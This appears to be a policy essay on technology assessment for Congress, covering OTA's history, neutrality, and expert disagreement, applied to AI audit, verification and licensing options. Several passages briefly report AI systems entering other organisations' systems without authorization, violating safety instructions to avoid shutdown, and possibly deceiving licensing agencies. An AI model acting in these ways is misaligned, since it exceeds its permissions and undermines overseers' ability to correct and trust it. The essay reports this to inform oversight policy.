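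Among other improvements, the reviewers suggested a sourcebook on an option that OTA often offered, "More funds for R&D!" It would have collected studies of what happened when governments changed research budgets or priorities, but OTA's budget was too tight to pay for it. A modern assessment body could use a similar sourcebook on audits, covering what happened when governments required them in banking, aviation or medicine.

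### A constructed example: outside audits of AI developers

Suppose a House committee asks an assessment body whether frontier AI developers should have to submit to outside audits. The example is hypothetical, but the accord and the bill in it are real. The staff choose a policy objective of giving Congress and the public, at a reasonable cost, reliable knowledge of whether developers are controlling the severe risks of their models. They compare four options.

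One option is to keep the present arrangements, which are mostly voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration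 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Newsday reported that the federal government also offers developers a voluntary national security review of the most advanced models, lasting up to a month before release. The framework for this is confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. The staff would also have to count state laws, because calling the present system purely voluntary would exaggerate how much a federal law would change. IAPP's *A View from DC* notes that California and New York have transparency laws for the most advanced models and that the Illinois legislature has passed a bill requiring third-party audits.

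Another option is mandatory publication and incident reporting. The staff can take the details from the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model they released. They would have to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, within 72 hours. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

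A more demanding option is review by independent verification organizations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license. This part of the bill covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifiers would see unredacted records and judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough. They would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. The bill has three sponsors from each party and is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

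The last option is government licensing, under which a developer would need a federal agency's approval to release a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act would license the inspectors but not the models.

The staff might summarize their analysis like this:

| Option | Expected effect | Strength of evidence | Cost and who bears it | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangements | Six companies get some outside checking, by auditors they choose | Weak, because the first deadlines have not passed | Low for companies and taxpayers; the public bears the harm from anything the auditors miss | A company misses its deadlines, or audits lead to no changes |
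| Publication and incident reporting | Outsiders can compare plans, and the government hears of accidents sooner | Fair that companies would publish, since some states require it; weak that this makes models safer | Developers' staff time, and officials to read the reports | Vague plans, heavy redaction, or incidents that journalists reveal first |
| Independent verification | Specialists see internal records and can alert the government | Weak, because nobody has tried it on this scale | Developers pay the verifiers; the government pays to supervise them | Too few verifiers, or reports that never find a serious fault |
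| Government licensing | The agency can stop a dangerous model before release, but safe ones also wait | Weak for AI; better for products with established tests, such as medicines | Taxpayers or developers fund a large expert agency; developers and users bear delays | Long queues, approval of every application, or a disaster with an approved model |

Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. Companies therefore sometimes report their failures when no law requires it. But the incidents also show that their controls did not always work, and outsiders cannot tell how many other incidents the companies have not disclosed.

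Independent verification needs the most explanation. The fees probably would not matter much. If a verifier charged $20 million a year, an assumed figure, that would be about 0.6 percent of the $3.3 billion the smallest covered developer spends annually on AI development. Companies are more likely to worry about leaks and delays. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry objected to the auditing and data-sharing requirements in the draft behind the FRONTIER Act.

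The verifiers' incentives are more of a concern. Since developers would hire them, a verifier that found few faults might get more work. To counter this, the bill before the House of Representatives would require the department to revoke a verifier's license if the models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a good reason to look hard for faults, but also a reason to report every conceivable fault, burying the serious ones among them. The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only if they could prove willful misconduct. This protection might be necessary to get anyone to take the job, but it would also remove one reason to do it carefully. The staff should describe both effects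 and say that they do not know which is larger.

Verifiers would also have to decide whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risks enough for its expected benefits to outweigh them, taking into account how likely and how large the benefits and risks were. There is no settled way to calculate this, so two competent verifiers could read the same records and disagree.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article from Fathom, says verification is advancing in the states through bills, studies and pilots. Fathom developed the idea and is one of its main advocates, so it has good reason to make verification sound established. Since even Fathom does not describe it as a proven system, the staff can safely treat it as largely untried.

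### The limits of a list of options

The objective in this example is reliable knowledge, which favors publication and verification. If the staff had instead written "to prevent AI models from causing a catastrophe," licensing would look stronger, because it could stop a release. If they had written "to limit severe risks without slowing American developers," the accord would look better. None of these objectives names an option, so all three could seem balanced. The committee had also tilted the study by asking about audits. The staff could reduce this problem by comparing the options under two or three objectives and telling members which conclusions change.

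A list also directs attention to the options on it. This one leaves out a slowdown in development, which Anthropic has called for, and making developers pay for any damage their models do. It even leaves out a kind of audit in the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers above the $1 billion spending threshold to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own published plans. That check would be easier than judging whether the plans were any good, and some members might prefer it. Few readers comparing the listed options would notice the omission. A short list of the options that the staff rejected, with reasons, would help more than a general warning that some options may be missing.

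Congress could choose several of the four options together, as the FRONTIER Act does with publication and verification, and the companies could keep to the accord whatever Congress did. But the table also makes the options look mutually exclusive.

Estimates of what untried rules would do rest on little evidence, and a table with every box filled in can hide this. When OTA studied taggants, manufacturers had already added them to 6.4 million pounds of explosives in a trial, according to the National Academies. The government also had years of bombing statistics, but OTA still could not say how many bombings taggants would solve. AI verification has had no comparable trial, and the events it is supposed to prevent are rare. The FRONTIER Act addresses single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Several years without such an incident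 would not prove that the verifiers were doing a good job.

The staff could look for more direct evidence, for instance by giving several would-be verifiers a model with a known hidden flaw and counting how many find it. They could also split the question as OTA did, asking first whether verifiers can detect dangerous flaws and then how useful the system would be if they can. Congress probably could not wait for results from the real system. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its rules, and developers would have up to a year after it licensed the first available verifier to hire one. Even if the department issued that license the day its rules were due, some developers might not have a verifier until about 18 months after the law passed.

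A thorough list can also be too long to use. Asking GAO's nine questions about four options produces 36 answers. Verification alone comes in many versions, depending on who pays the verifiers, whether victims can sue them and how much of their reports the public sees. Even two possible answers to each would make eight versions. These details may matter more to Congress than the broad choice among four options. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo told a conference in September that disclosure and third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. If he is right, members will spend more time arguing about which kind of audit to require than about whether to require one.

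An assessment body can make a long list of options easier to use by matching them to what members want, without recommending any. If members mainly want to hear about accidents quickly, mandatory incident reporting would probably do that at the lowest cost. If they want an outsider to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, publication won't be enough. If they want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, they will need licensing or emergency powers, because a verifier can only report what it finds.

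## Whether neutrality is possible and whether it protects the body

OTA had a practical reason to avoid taking sides, because accusations of partisanship had nearly destroyed it in the 1970s. Members of the Technology Assessment Board were placing their own aides on OTA's staff, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* (2005). When the first director, Emilio Daddario, suddenly resigned in May 1977, the press reported claims that Senator Edward Kennedy, the Board's chairman, had pushed him out to make room for a Kennedy aide. Daddario denied it, but a week later a Republican quit the Board, complaining that Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation."

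The next director, Russell Peterson, stopped Board members from choosing the staff. When one senator threatened to halve the budget, Peterson answered that he would rather have half the money and a credible organization. He then drew up a list of large, long-term subjects to study, which Senator Orrin Hatch attacked because it included population growth and contraception. Peterson left within 18 months.

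John Gibbons, who became OTA's director in 1979, steered it away from controversy and refused to endorse legislation, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019). In 1991, a joint project of two think tanks, the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Brookings Institution, reported that both parties found OTA highly credible. The project attributed this largely to OTA's "efforts to avoid taking firm stands on policy issues."

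### Two arguments for withholding recommendations

The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), explained OTA's neutrality as a survival strategy. He argued that whether experts close to politics take sides depends on whom they work for. A president's adviser does well by helping the president win, but OTA served two parties, two chambers and dozens of committees, and a report that pleased some members could anger others who voted on its budget. Its safest course was to favor nobody, whatever the staff privately thought. According to The New Atlantis, OTA went beyond its statute to keep both parties on its side by requiring a committee's senior minority member to agree before it accepted the chair's request.

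If Bimber is right, neutrality protects an office only while power is spread widely. According to Graves and Schuman, House committees lost a third of their staff between 1994 and 1996, while the staff of House leaders more than doubled between 1994 and 2016. A revived office might depend on a few party leaders for its survival, and it would then have less reason to stay neutral.

Roger Pielke, another political scientist, offers a different defense of the neutral adviser, that legislators end up with a better choice. His book *The Honest Broker* (2007) describes four ways for scientists to give advice. American Scientist explains them with Pielke's example of a visitor who wants to know where to eat. A "pure scientist" describes a healthy diet, a "science arbiter" answers whatever questions the visitor asks, an "issue advocate" steers the visitor to a favorite restaurant, and an "honest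 broker" describes all the restaurants and lets the visitor pick. The broker tries "to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice" (quoted in Adler 2007, *Devaluing Science*). In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke calls open advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects when scientists pass advocacy off as plain science.

Bimber's and Pielke's arguments usually lead to the same behavior, but they conflict when an option is unpopular. Suppose the leaders of both parties dismiss pausing frontier AI development. Pielke's honest broker would still have to describe that option. An office worried about next year's budget would be tempted to leave it out, and both parties would still see the office as neutral if it did.

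### Values in the framing, and citizens as a remedy

Richard Sclove, founder of the Loka Institute, a nonprofit that wants the public to have more say over technology, argued in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010) that expert impartiality is a myth because experts must choose what to include. He quotes a 2004 European review of assessment methods, in which scholars pointed out that analysts have to decide which effects are relevant and which criteria to judge them by. Because both decisions depend partly on values, the scholars thought it impossible to separate neutral advice fully from political choice.

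OTA routinely judged technologies by their effects on efficiency, economic growth, safety and national security. Sclove observed that these are values too, although they are so common in Washington that people there rarely notice them. OTA hardly ever asked how a technology might change the way a democracy works.

Sclove did not think OTA could solve this by inviting experts who disagreed, because they may still share an interest in more money for their field and less government interference in it. Interest groups also overlook some effects. Sclove imagined an early study of window screens, private cars and home air conditioning, with advisers from consumer, labor, environmental and business groups. They would have discussed prices, wages, pollution and zoning, but probably nobody would have asked whether neighbors would stop talking to one another. An AI panel could also spend months on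 cyberattacks and jobs without asking what happens to elections when most voters get their political information from chatbots run by a few companies.

Sclove's remedy was to add ordinary citizens, and his main model was the Danish consensus conference. A panel of laypeople listens to experts and then questions them in public. The panel writes its own report, usually 15 to 30 pages, and the experts may correct only factual errors. On the fourth day, the panel presents the report to the press in the parliament building. Conferences in the late 1980s influenced Danish laws that limited genetic screening by employers and insurers and banned the irradiation of all foods except dry spices. Such exercises typically take between two months and a year, including preparation.

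According to the Congressional Research Service, one former OTA staff member called the charge that OTA lacked citizen participation "outrageous" because the whole process was participatory. OTA did consult about 2,000 outside experts a year. Sclove correctly replied that representatives of organized groups are not ordinary citizens. Jon Peha and two colleagues, whom Sclove also quotes, argued that each report should strive to be neutral and complete, because rival reports from openly ideological groups would not work in Congress.

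Staff at the Office of Technology Assessment had already accepted much of Sclove's premise. The office's 1993 review called absolute objectivity "virtually impossible" and urged analysts to be explicit about their value choices. Sclove showed that an assessment always contains values, but stating them openly seems the best answer available, because members can then use an assessment even if they reject its values. A member who cares little about economic growth can skip the growth column of a table, but would find it much harder to get anything useful from a recommendation that rests on growth.

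In an AI study, citizens are as well placed as anybody to say how much risk is worth taking for better medicines, or who should bear it. But to find out whether a model can evade its operators, they would depend on experts from the same small pool that the staff use. A citizens' panel also tends to reach conclusions about what the government should do. An assessment body could publish those conclusions next to its own report, as evidence of what informed people want, without endorsing them. Some members of Congress might resent this, since they consider it their job to speak for the public. In Denmark, according to Sclove, members of parliament generally appreciated the conferences.

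### The missile-defense dispute

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to build a defense against ballistic missiles. OTA hired Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, to study the use of lasers and other beam weapons in space. It published his study in April 1984 as a background paper, without the usual advisory panel. Carter wrote that such a defense had very little chance of working as promised, and that the prospect "should not serve as the basis of public expectation or national policy."

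That sentence begins with a finding and ends with something very close to a recommendation. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a member could accept the statement and still vote for the program. A senator who agreed that the shield would probably fail might still have wanted the research, perhaps to put pressure on the Soviet Union, but could hardly have voted to make the shield a basis for national policy after agreeing that it should not be one.

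The Pentagon and the White House objected strongly. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a paper the same year accusing at least one part of OTA of caring more about discrediting the missile shield than about balanced analysis. Heritage also accused Carter of disclosing highly sensitive information, and cited experts from the missile-defense program and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who disputed the study's accuracy. Gibbons had three analysts review the study. They praised it and told him not to withdraw it, but Heritage described all three as unsympathetic to missile defense. If that was true, their approval counts for less. Some of the critics also had an interest in the dispute, because they worked for the program.

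Better procedures improved OTA's later reports but did not end the quarrel. OTA followed its normal procedures for a second report in 1985, which The New Atlantis considers more thorough and balanced than Carter's. It still offered supporters of the shield little hope, and they disliked it too. In a third report in 1988, OTA concluded that the defense could destroy at best "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. Democrats used the report to argue for scaling back the program. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that year that OTA's work on the subject was "both pernicious and distorted."

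Rush Holt, a physicist who served in the House, defended OTA in 2016, saying that the technology clearly would not work as claimed and that OTA had said so. Peter Blair, the former assistant director, told Statecraft that the debate was largely technical and that the evidence at the time was fairly clear. Both are good defenses of Carter's finding, but they don't extend to his remark about national policy, because physicists are no better qualified than senators to make that judgment.

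OTA was just as blunt about polygraphs, which the Reagan administration wanted to use more widely, and in 1988 Congress strictly limited their use by employers. OTA's bluntness on this subject did it no comparable harm, probably because far fewer politicians had staked their reputations on polygraphs.

The missile dispute did not lead Congress to defund OTA at the time, either. Republicans controlled the Senate when the first two reports appeared, and OTA's inflation-adjusted budget did not peak until 1992.

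### The closure in 1995

Republicans won control of the House in November 1994 for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut Congress's own spending. Representative Ron Packard, whose subcommittee wrote the bill that ended OTA's funding, told the House that OTA had done a good job, but that other agencies did the same work and GAO and CRS could take over anything essential. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors, not scientists, and that the other agencies would probably face cuts of their own. As he expected, both agencies shrank. Between 1994 and 1996 GAO lost a fifth of its staff and CRS an eighth, and GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002.

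Closing OTA saved only about $22 million a year, around 1 percent of Congress's budget for itself. Senator Harry Reid, a Democrat, still called the office "a luxury". Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican member of OTA's Board, credited it with saving $368 million on a single computer purchase by the Social Security Administration. GAO had also found problems with that purchase, so OTA may not deserve all the credit, but a tenth of that sum would have paid for more than a year of OTA's work.

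OTA's critics had a better case when they said it was too slow. Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee, later said that OTA had no feel for the "legislative rhythm." Julie Gorte, a former staff member, answered that OTA mostly worked on slow-building problems, which she called "termites in the basement," rather than on immediate threats.

Republicans rarely complained of bias in public, but according to The New Atlantis, many privately thought OTA too liberal, and some still resented the missile-defense reports. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) attributes the closure to a political grudge. Blair doubts that the missile reports were the main cause, and Graves and Schuman think symbolism mattered far more. The new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted to eliminate a whole agency of Congress before making deeper cuts in the executive branch. April 1995 testimony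 by David Mason of the Heritage Foundation supports this explanation. He said OTA did "good work and useful work" and could even be a model for other agencies, but he still wanted Congress to abolish it to give Republicans the moral authority to cut elsewhere.

OTA was easy to sacrifice because few members would miss it. It mainly served committee leaders, and about a third of the members of the new Congress had just arrived, many of whom had barely heard of it. But several senior Republicans defended it, including Grassley, Senator Ted Stevens and Representative Henry Hyde.

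Representative Amo Houghton, also a Republican, proposed moving most of OTA into the Congressional Research Service (CRS), with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million. According to CRS's history, the amendment failed, but the same history quotes a Senate committee report that the House had adopted a transfer. The committee opposed a merger because it thought this would substantially harm CRS. The Librarian of Congress, whose library includes CRS, also fought the idea. Congress ended OTA's funding without a transfer.

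Cato Unbound attributes OTA's closure partly to its neutrality. It argues that OTA made few enemies by avoiding controversy but also had no loyal supporters, and that a less neutral OTA might have survived with one party's backing. The historian Gregory Kunkle similarly wrote in 1995 that OTA risked "becoming invisible."

Openly siding with the Democrats probably would not have saved OTA. The Democratic Study Group, a caucus of liberal House Democrats, used public money to produce well-regarded research, and Gingrich cut off that money soon after he became Speaker. GAO and CRS lost staff but survived, apparently because Congress used them routinely. Bimber noted that OTA's role in policymaking was less formal and less established than theirs.

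So neutrality probably helped OTA survive the 1980s, but it gave new members of Congress no reason to fight for the office. Neutrality might protect a new office less. Gibbons warned in 2005 that a revived OTA would not be safe if its studies kept proving inconvenient to "vested political interests." Blair was not sure that this explained OTA's closure in 1995, but told Statecraft that it could well be true today.

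### Whether a body that recommends nothing can still warn

An assessment body can warn that a danger is severe or close, as strongly as its evidence allows, without recommending a policy. The 1972 Act required OTA to give early indications of harmful effects. If tests showed that an AI model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, an assessment body's staff could say so in the first line of the summary and state how sure they were.

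The staff could also warn Congress that time was running out. Once a developer publishes the files that make up a model, nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded, even if Congress later passes a law. Members who want to be able to stop such a model therefore have to act before it is published. This warning is urgent, but it passes the test that Carter's sentence failed, because a member who thinks the benefits of open publication are worth the risk could accept all of it and still vote against a restriction.

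In practice, staff who are used to staying neutral may not write so plainly. Sclove quotes a former OTA project director who said in 1993 that the agency's analysis was often too "safe" because the staff were not risk takers. Sclove also thought OTA preferred established experts to unconventional ones, which is a handicap if outsiders are the first to notice a danger. The usual format of an assessment can also weaken a warning. If the staff list the drawback of doing nothing as "possible mass casualties" and that of a new law as "higher compliance costs," a hurried reader sees one drawback on each side. The staff need to say how large and how likely each drawback is.

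Overwhelming evidence might justify favoring an option, as many congressional staff told OTA's reviewers in 1993. But most also thought OTA took a risk whenever it recommended anything, and the reviewers concluded that such advice needed very solid data. Data that solid will seldom exist for frontier AI before the harm occurs, so a body that waited for overwhelming evidence would rarely favor an option.

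A firm finding about AI would often sound like support for one side. Suppose the staff found that no developer can reliably stop its most capable model from disobeying instructions. Sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act would quote the finding in the House, and companies that oppose regulation would question the staff's motives. If the staff found that the danger was remote, the two sides would swap roles. Pielke writes in *Mr. Pielke Goes to Washington* that on the most politicized issues, evidence that suits neither side may also be unwelcome, especially when it is nuanced or uncertain.

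The choice of words can also favor a side. If hardly anybody has tested a model, the staff can truthfully write either that there is no evidence it is dangerous or that there is no evidence it is safe. The first wording suggests that the government should have to prove the model is dangerous before it acts, and the second that the developer should have to prove it is safe before release. The staff can leave that choice to Congress by reporting which tests were run, the results, and what the tests could have missed. They should call a model "safe" only by a standard that they name.

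Assumptions about the future cause similar trouble. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology, Pielke has accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, of "stealth issue advocacy," meaning it slips contestable assumptions into its analysis. An AI report that assumed rapid progress would invite the same accusation from opponents of regulation, and one that assumed slow progress would invite it from people worried about catastrophe. The staff could show how their findings change under each assumption.

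If OTA's staff became convinced that Congress had to act, they could avoid becoming advocates by giving their findings to the Technology Assessment Board, whose elected members could make the recommendation themselves. Under OTA's statute, the Board may report its own recommendation, but only with votes from both parties.

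## Reporting disagreement among experts

An assessment body needs experts to agree on enough of the facts to describe what each policy option would probably bring, but not on what the legislature should do. This can require less agreement than it seems, because experts who dispute a premise can often still agree on what would follow from it. When OTA studied taggants, for example, nobody could say whether the markers would ever be ready, so OTA estimated what a program would achieve if they were.

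Experts on frontier AI disagree about many premises. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large international group of researchers, reported that some experts thought severe risks were decades away, while others thought they could arrive within a few years. Its writers also still disagreed among themselves on "several questions, minor and major." A legislator who hears only that experts disagree cannot tell whether to wait for more research or guard against the worst case, because that choice depends on what the experts disagree about.

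### Mechanisms, likelihoods and values

Some disputes are about how an AI system would cause harm. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist, argues that marginal risk is what matters, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could do without it. According to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, he gave the example of a 2023 MIT class that showed a language model could help malicious people create a biological weapon, though all the information involved was also on Wikipedia.

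Models have since improved. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that they can provide expert-level laboratory instructions, and that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons. But it is still unclear how much the need for physical materials holds novices back. Safeguards on models are worth a lot if most would-be attackers lack information, but if they mainly lack materials, Congress might do better to regulate who can buy the materials.

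Experts who agree on how AI could cause harm can still disagree about how likely that harm is. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), AI systems in laboratory tests have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. One researcher may see this as an early sign that people will lose control of such systems. Another may accept the same results but expect developers to fix the problem before any system is capable enough to do great harm. Their estimates also depend on how fast they expect AI to improve. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

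Disagreements about values can persist even when experts accept the same facts and probabilities. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an example. Developers in poorer countries have adapted them to predict crop yields and read medical images. But nobody can recall them, and users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of other models. Two experts might agree on all of this and still disagree about restricting such models, because one gives more weight to the patients and farmers who would benefit and the other to the people a misused model might kill.

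Value judgments are harder to spot in a ranking. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. An expert who gives one AI risk priority over another combines judgments about how likely each harm is, how many people it would affect, and how much each kind of harm matters. An assessment body that consults experts this way should ask for these judgments separately, because legislators may want to accept the experts' estimates of likelihood but apply their own priorities.

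### How far apart the experts are

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to advanced AI leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5 percent for some wordings and 10 percent for another.

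The higher median came from the narrower question, which asked only about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by a failure to control AI. A narrow event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Different researchers answered each version, so no one gave contradictory answers, but the answers clearly depended on more than settled beliefs about the probability. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers took the danger seriously, but weak evidence of how large it is. People who are skilled at building AI systems are also not necessarily good at forecasting what society will do with them.

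There is also a lot of disagreement about how to manage the risks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found unsettled questions at every stage of the process, from defining what a system is for to deciding how much risk is acceptable. They sorted the problems by cause:

- experts lack a scientific or technical consensus;
- a new AI safety practice conflicts with established methods of risk management;
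- experts agree on what to do, but organizations do it badly or not at all.

This classification would help a legislature because the causes call for different responses. Congress can fund research where knowledge is missing and ask standards bodies to reconcile conflicting methods. Where companies are failing to do what experts agree they should, it can consider a requirement without waiting for more evidence. Ziosi and colleagues warn against judging a field by the number of open problems on their list, because researchers may have hardly explored a topic with only a few.

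### One policy option under two estimates

Suppose a committee is considering government licensing of frontier models. In this invented example, licensing would cost $200 billion over ten years, mostly by delaying useful products, and would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe in that period by a quarter. A catastrophe would do $20 trillion of damage. One expert puts the chance of catastrophe without licensing at 0.1 percent, and another puts it at 10 percent.

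| | Chance of 0.1% | Chance of 10% | Average of the two (5.05%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damage without licensing | $20 billion | $2,000 billion | $1,010 billion |
| Expected damage that licensing prevents | $5 billion | $500 billion | $252.5 billion |
| Cost of licensing | $200 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Net result | Loss of $195 billion | Gain of $300 billion | Gain of $52.5 billion |

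One expert thinks licensing would cost 40 times as much as it saves, and the other thinks it would be well worth the cost. The average of their estimates makes licensing look modestly worthwhile, which neither expert believes.

The answer also depends on how the staff average the estimates. When estimates are this far apart, some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Here it is 1 percent, and at that figure licensing would prevent only $50 billion of expected damage, less than it would cost. An analyst could therefore reverse the result through a technical choice that few members would notice.

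It would be more useful to tell members that, on these assumptions, the expected benefit of licensing exceeds its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 4 percent. Members can then ask why one expert's estimate is so far below that figure and the other's so far above it, and judge whose reasons are better. Those who would pay extra to avoid an irreversible disaster can set a lower threshold.

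Members can judge some options without settling the dispute. If an incident-reporting system cost $500 million and reduced the chance of catastrophe by a twentieth, it would prevent $1 billion of expected damage even at the 0.1 percent estimate, so both experts could support it.

The example is still too simple, because experts who disagree about the danger will probably also disagree about the remedy. The more worried expert might think that a model capable of escaping its developer's control could also deceive a licensing agency, and so expect licensing to cut the chance of catastrophe by only a twentieth. By that estimate, licensing would prevent $100 billion of damage at a cost of $200 billion. Both experts would then oppose licensing for nearly opposite reasons, and a survey that asked only whether they supported it would record agreement.

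### Consensus, options or a map of the dispute

A consensus report would use wording that both of these experts could accept. According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies' process has four stages: defining the study, choosing a committee of unpaid volunteers, gathering information and drafting, and having the draft reviewed.

Requiring a committee to agree on its wording can produce very persuasive findings. If an engineer from an AI company and one of the company's critics both sign a statement that current safeguards are inadequate, members of Congress have good reason to believe it. But any committee member can refuse to accept a sentence, and the easiest way to finish is often to weaken it. The engineer and the critic could readily agree that the risk of catastrophe "is uncertain and deserves further study." This is true, but members of Congress would not learn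 from it that one of the two considers the risk a hundred times larger than the other does.

Omissions from a consensus report are also hard to interpret. If the committee says nothing about AI systems deceiving their testers, readers cannot tell whether it found the evidence weak or dropped the subject because two members refused to sign. Peter Blair suggested in 2006 that the Academies create a unit that would work more like OTA, partly because the consensus process works less well for questions of value.

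In a report with options, which Jon Peha preferred, the staff can describe a dispute without both sides approving the description. They can also describe the dispute at the point where it affects the decision, for example by giving the cost of a shutdown order under each side's assumptions. The danger is that they will use one expert's estimate throughout and never mention that others reject it.

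A third kind of report sets out the disputed questions, who takes which side and why. It preserves the most information, but a member with only an hour to read it may not be able to tell which of 50 disputes could affect a vote. Ziosi and colleagues intend their list to guide research and governance work, and they deliberately propose no solutions. The best format for a legislature is probably a report that presents options and covers only the disputes that would change an option's expected effects. Experts may disagree about whether a language model understands what it writes, for example, but staff can leave this out if it makes no difference to an audit.

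### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* describes what AI experts do and do not agree on. World leaders asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a prominent Canadian AI researcher, to lead the work. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Shorter updates, including one by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, cover developments between editions. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat until the project finds a long-term international host.

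The 2026 edition covers what general-purpose AI can do, the emerging risks from the most capable systems, and ways to manage those risks. More than 30 people wrote it, with guidance from over 100 experts. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The reviewers of a later draft were senior researchers, a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, civil society groups, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no specific policy recommendations. They also didn't write policy options for a particular legislature, so their work could supply the findings for a technology assessment but could not replace one.

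According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, the writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and present the debate objectively. They should work toward consensus but may record dissenting views. Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, which governed the early publications, the chair had the final say on the scope, the writers and the wording. The chair could therefore keep a clear sentence that a few contributors disliked, rather than limit the text to what everyone would accept. The 2026 advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that people should think of AI as a normal technology. They would probably not both endorse any strong statement about extinction.

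The International AI Safety Report is most useful when it explains what a disagreement is about. On jobs, it reports that some economists expect new work to make up for the losses, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. It then gives the early evidence, which showed no effect on total employment but some signs of falling demand for junior workers in a few occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. A legislator can learn from this which statistics to watch. The 2026 edition also includes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for AI progress, ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

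The reports are less helpful on how many experts hold each view and how confident they are. The 2026 executive summary describes outcomes as "likely," "plausible" or "uncertain" without attaching probabilities. According to the introduction, "contributors differ on some points," but it does not list those points. On whether severe risks are decades or only years away, the 2025 edition contrasts "some" experts with "others," which could mean an even split or a handful of dissenters. Contributors do not have to endorse the text, which makes it easier to write but also makes it harder to know who supports a particular judgment.

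The chair's authority creates another problem. Before the 2026 launch, Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*). He may well be right, but a reader who disagrees might reasonably wonder how the report would differ under another chair.

Reviewers can influence the text, though readers seldom see how. Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* reports that Irish experts objected that early drafts neglected human rights, and that the writers addressed this in later versions. One of the Irish experts, Susan Leavy, joined the core writing group. The objection probably improved the report, but a legislator reading the final text would not know there had been a dispute. An assessment body could publish the main objections to its drafts along with its replies.

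### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to document scientific consensus and disagreements without prescribing policy. Shein (2026) reported in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* that the UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. The members come from 37 countries and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the panel.

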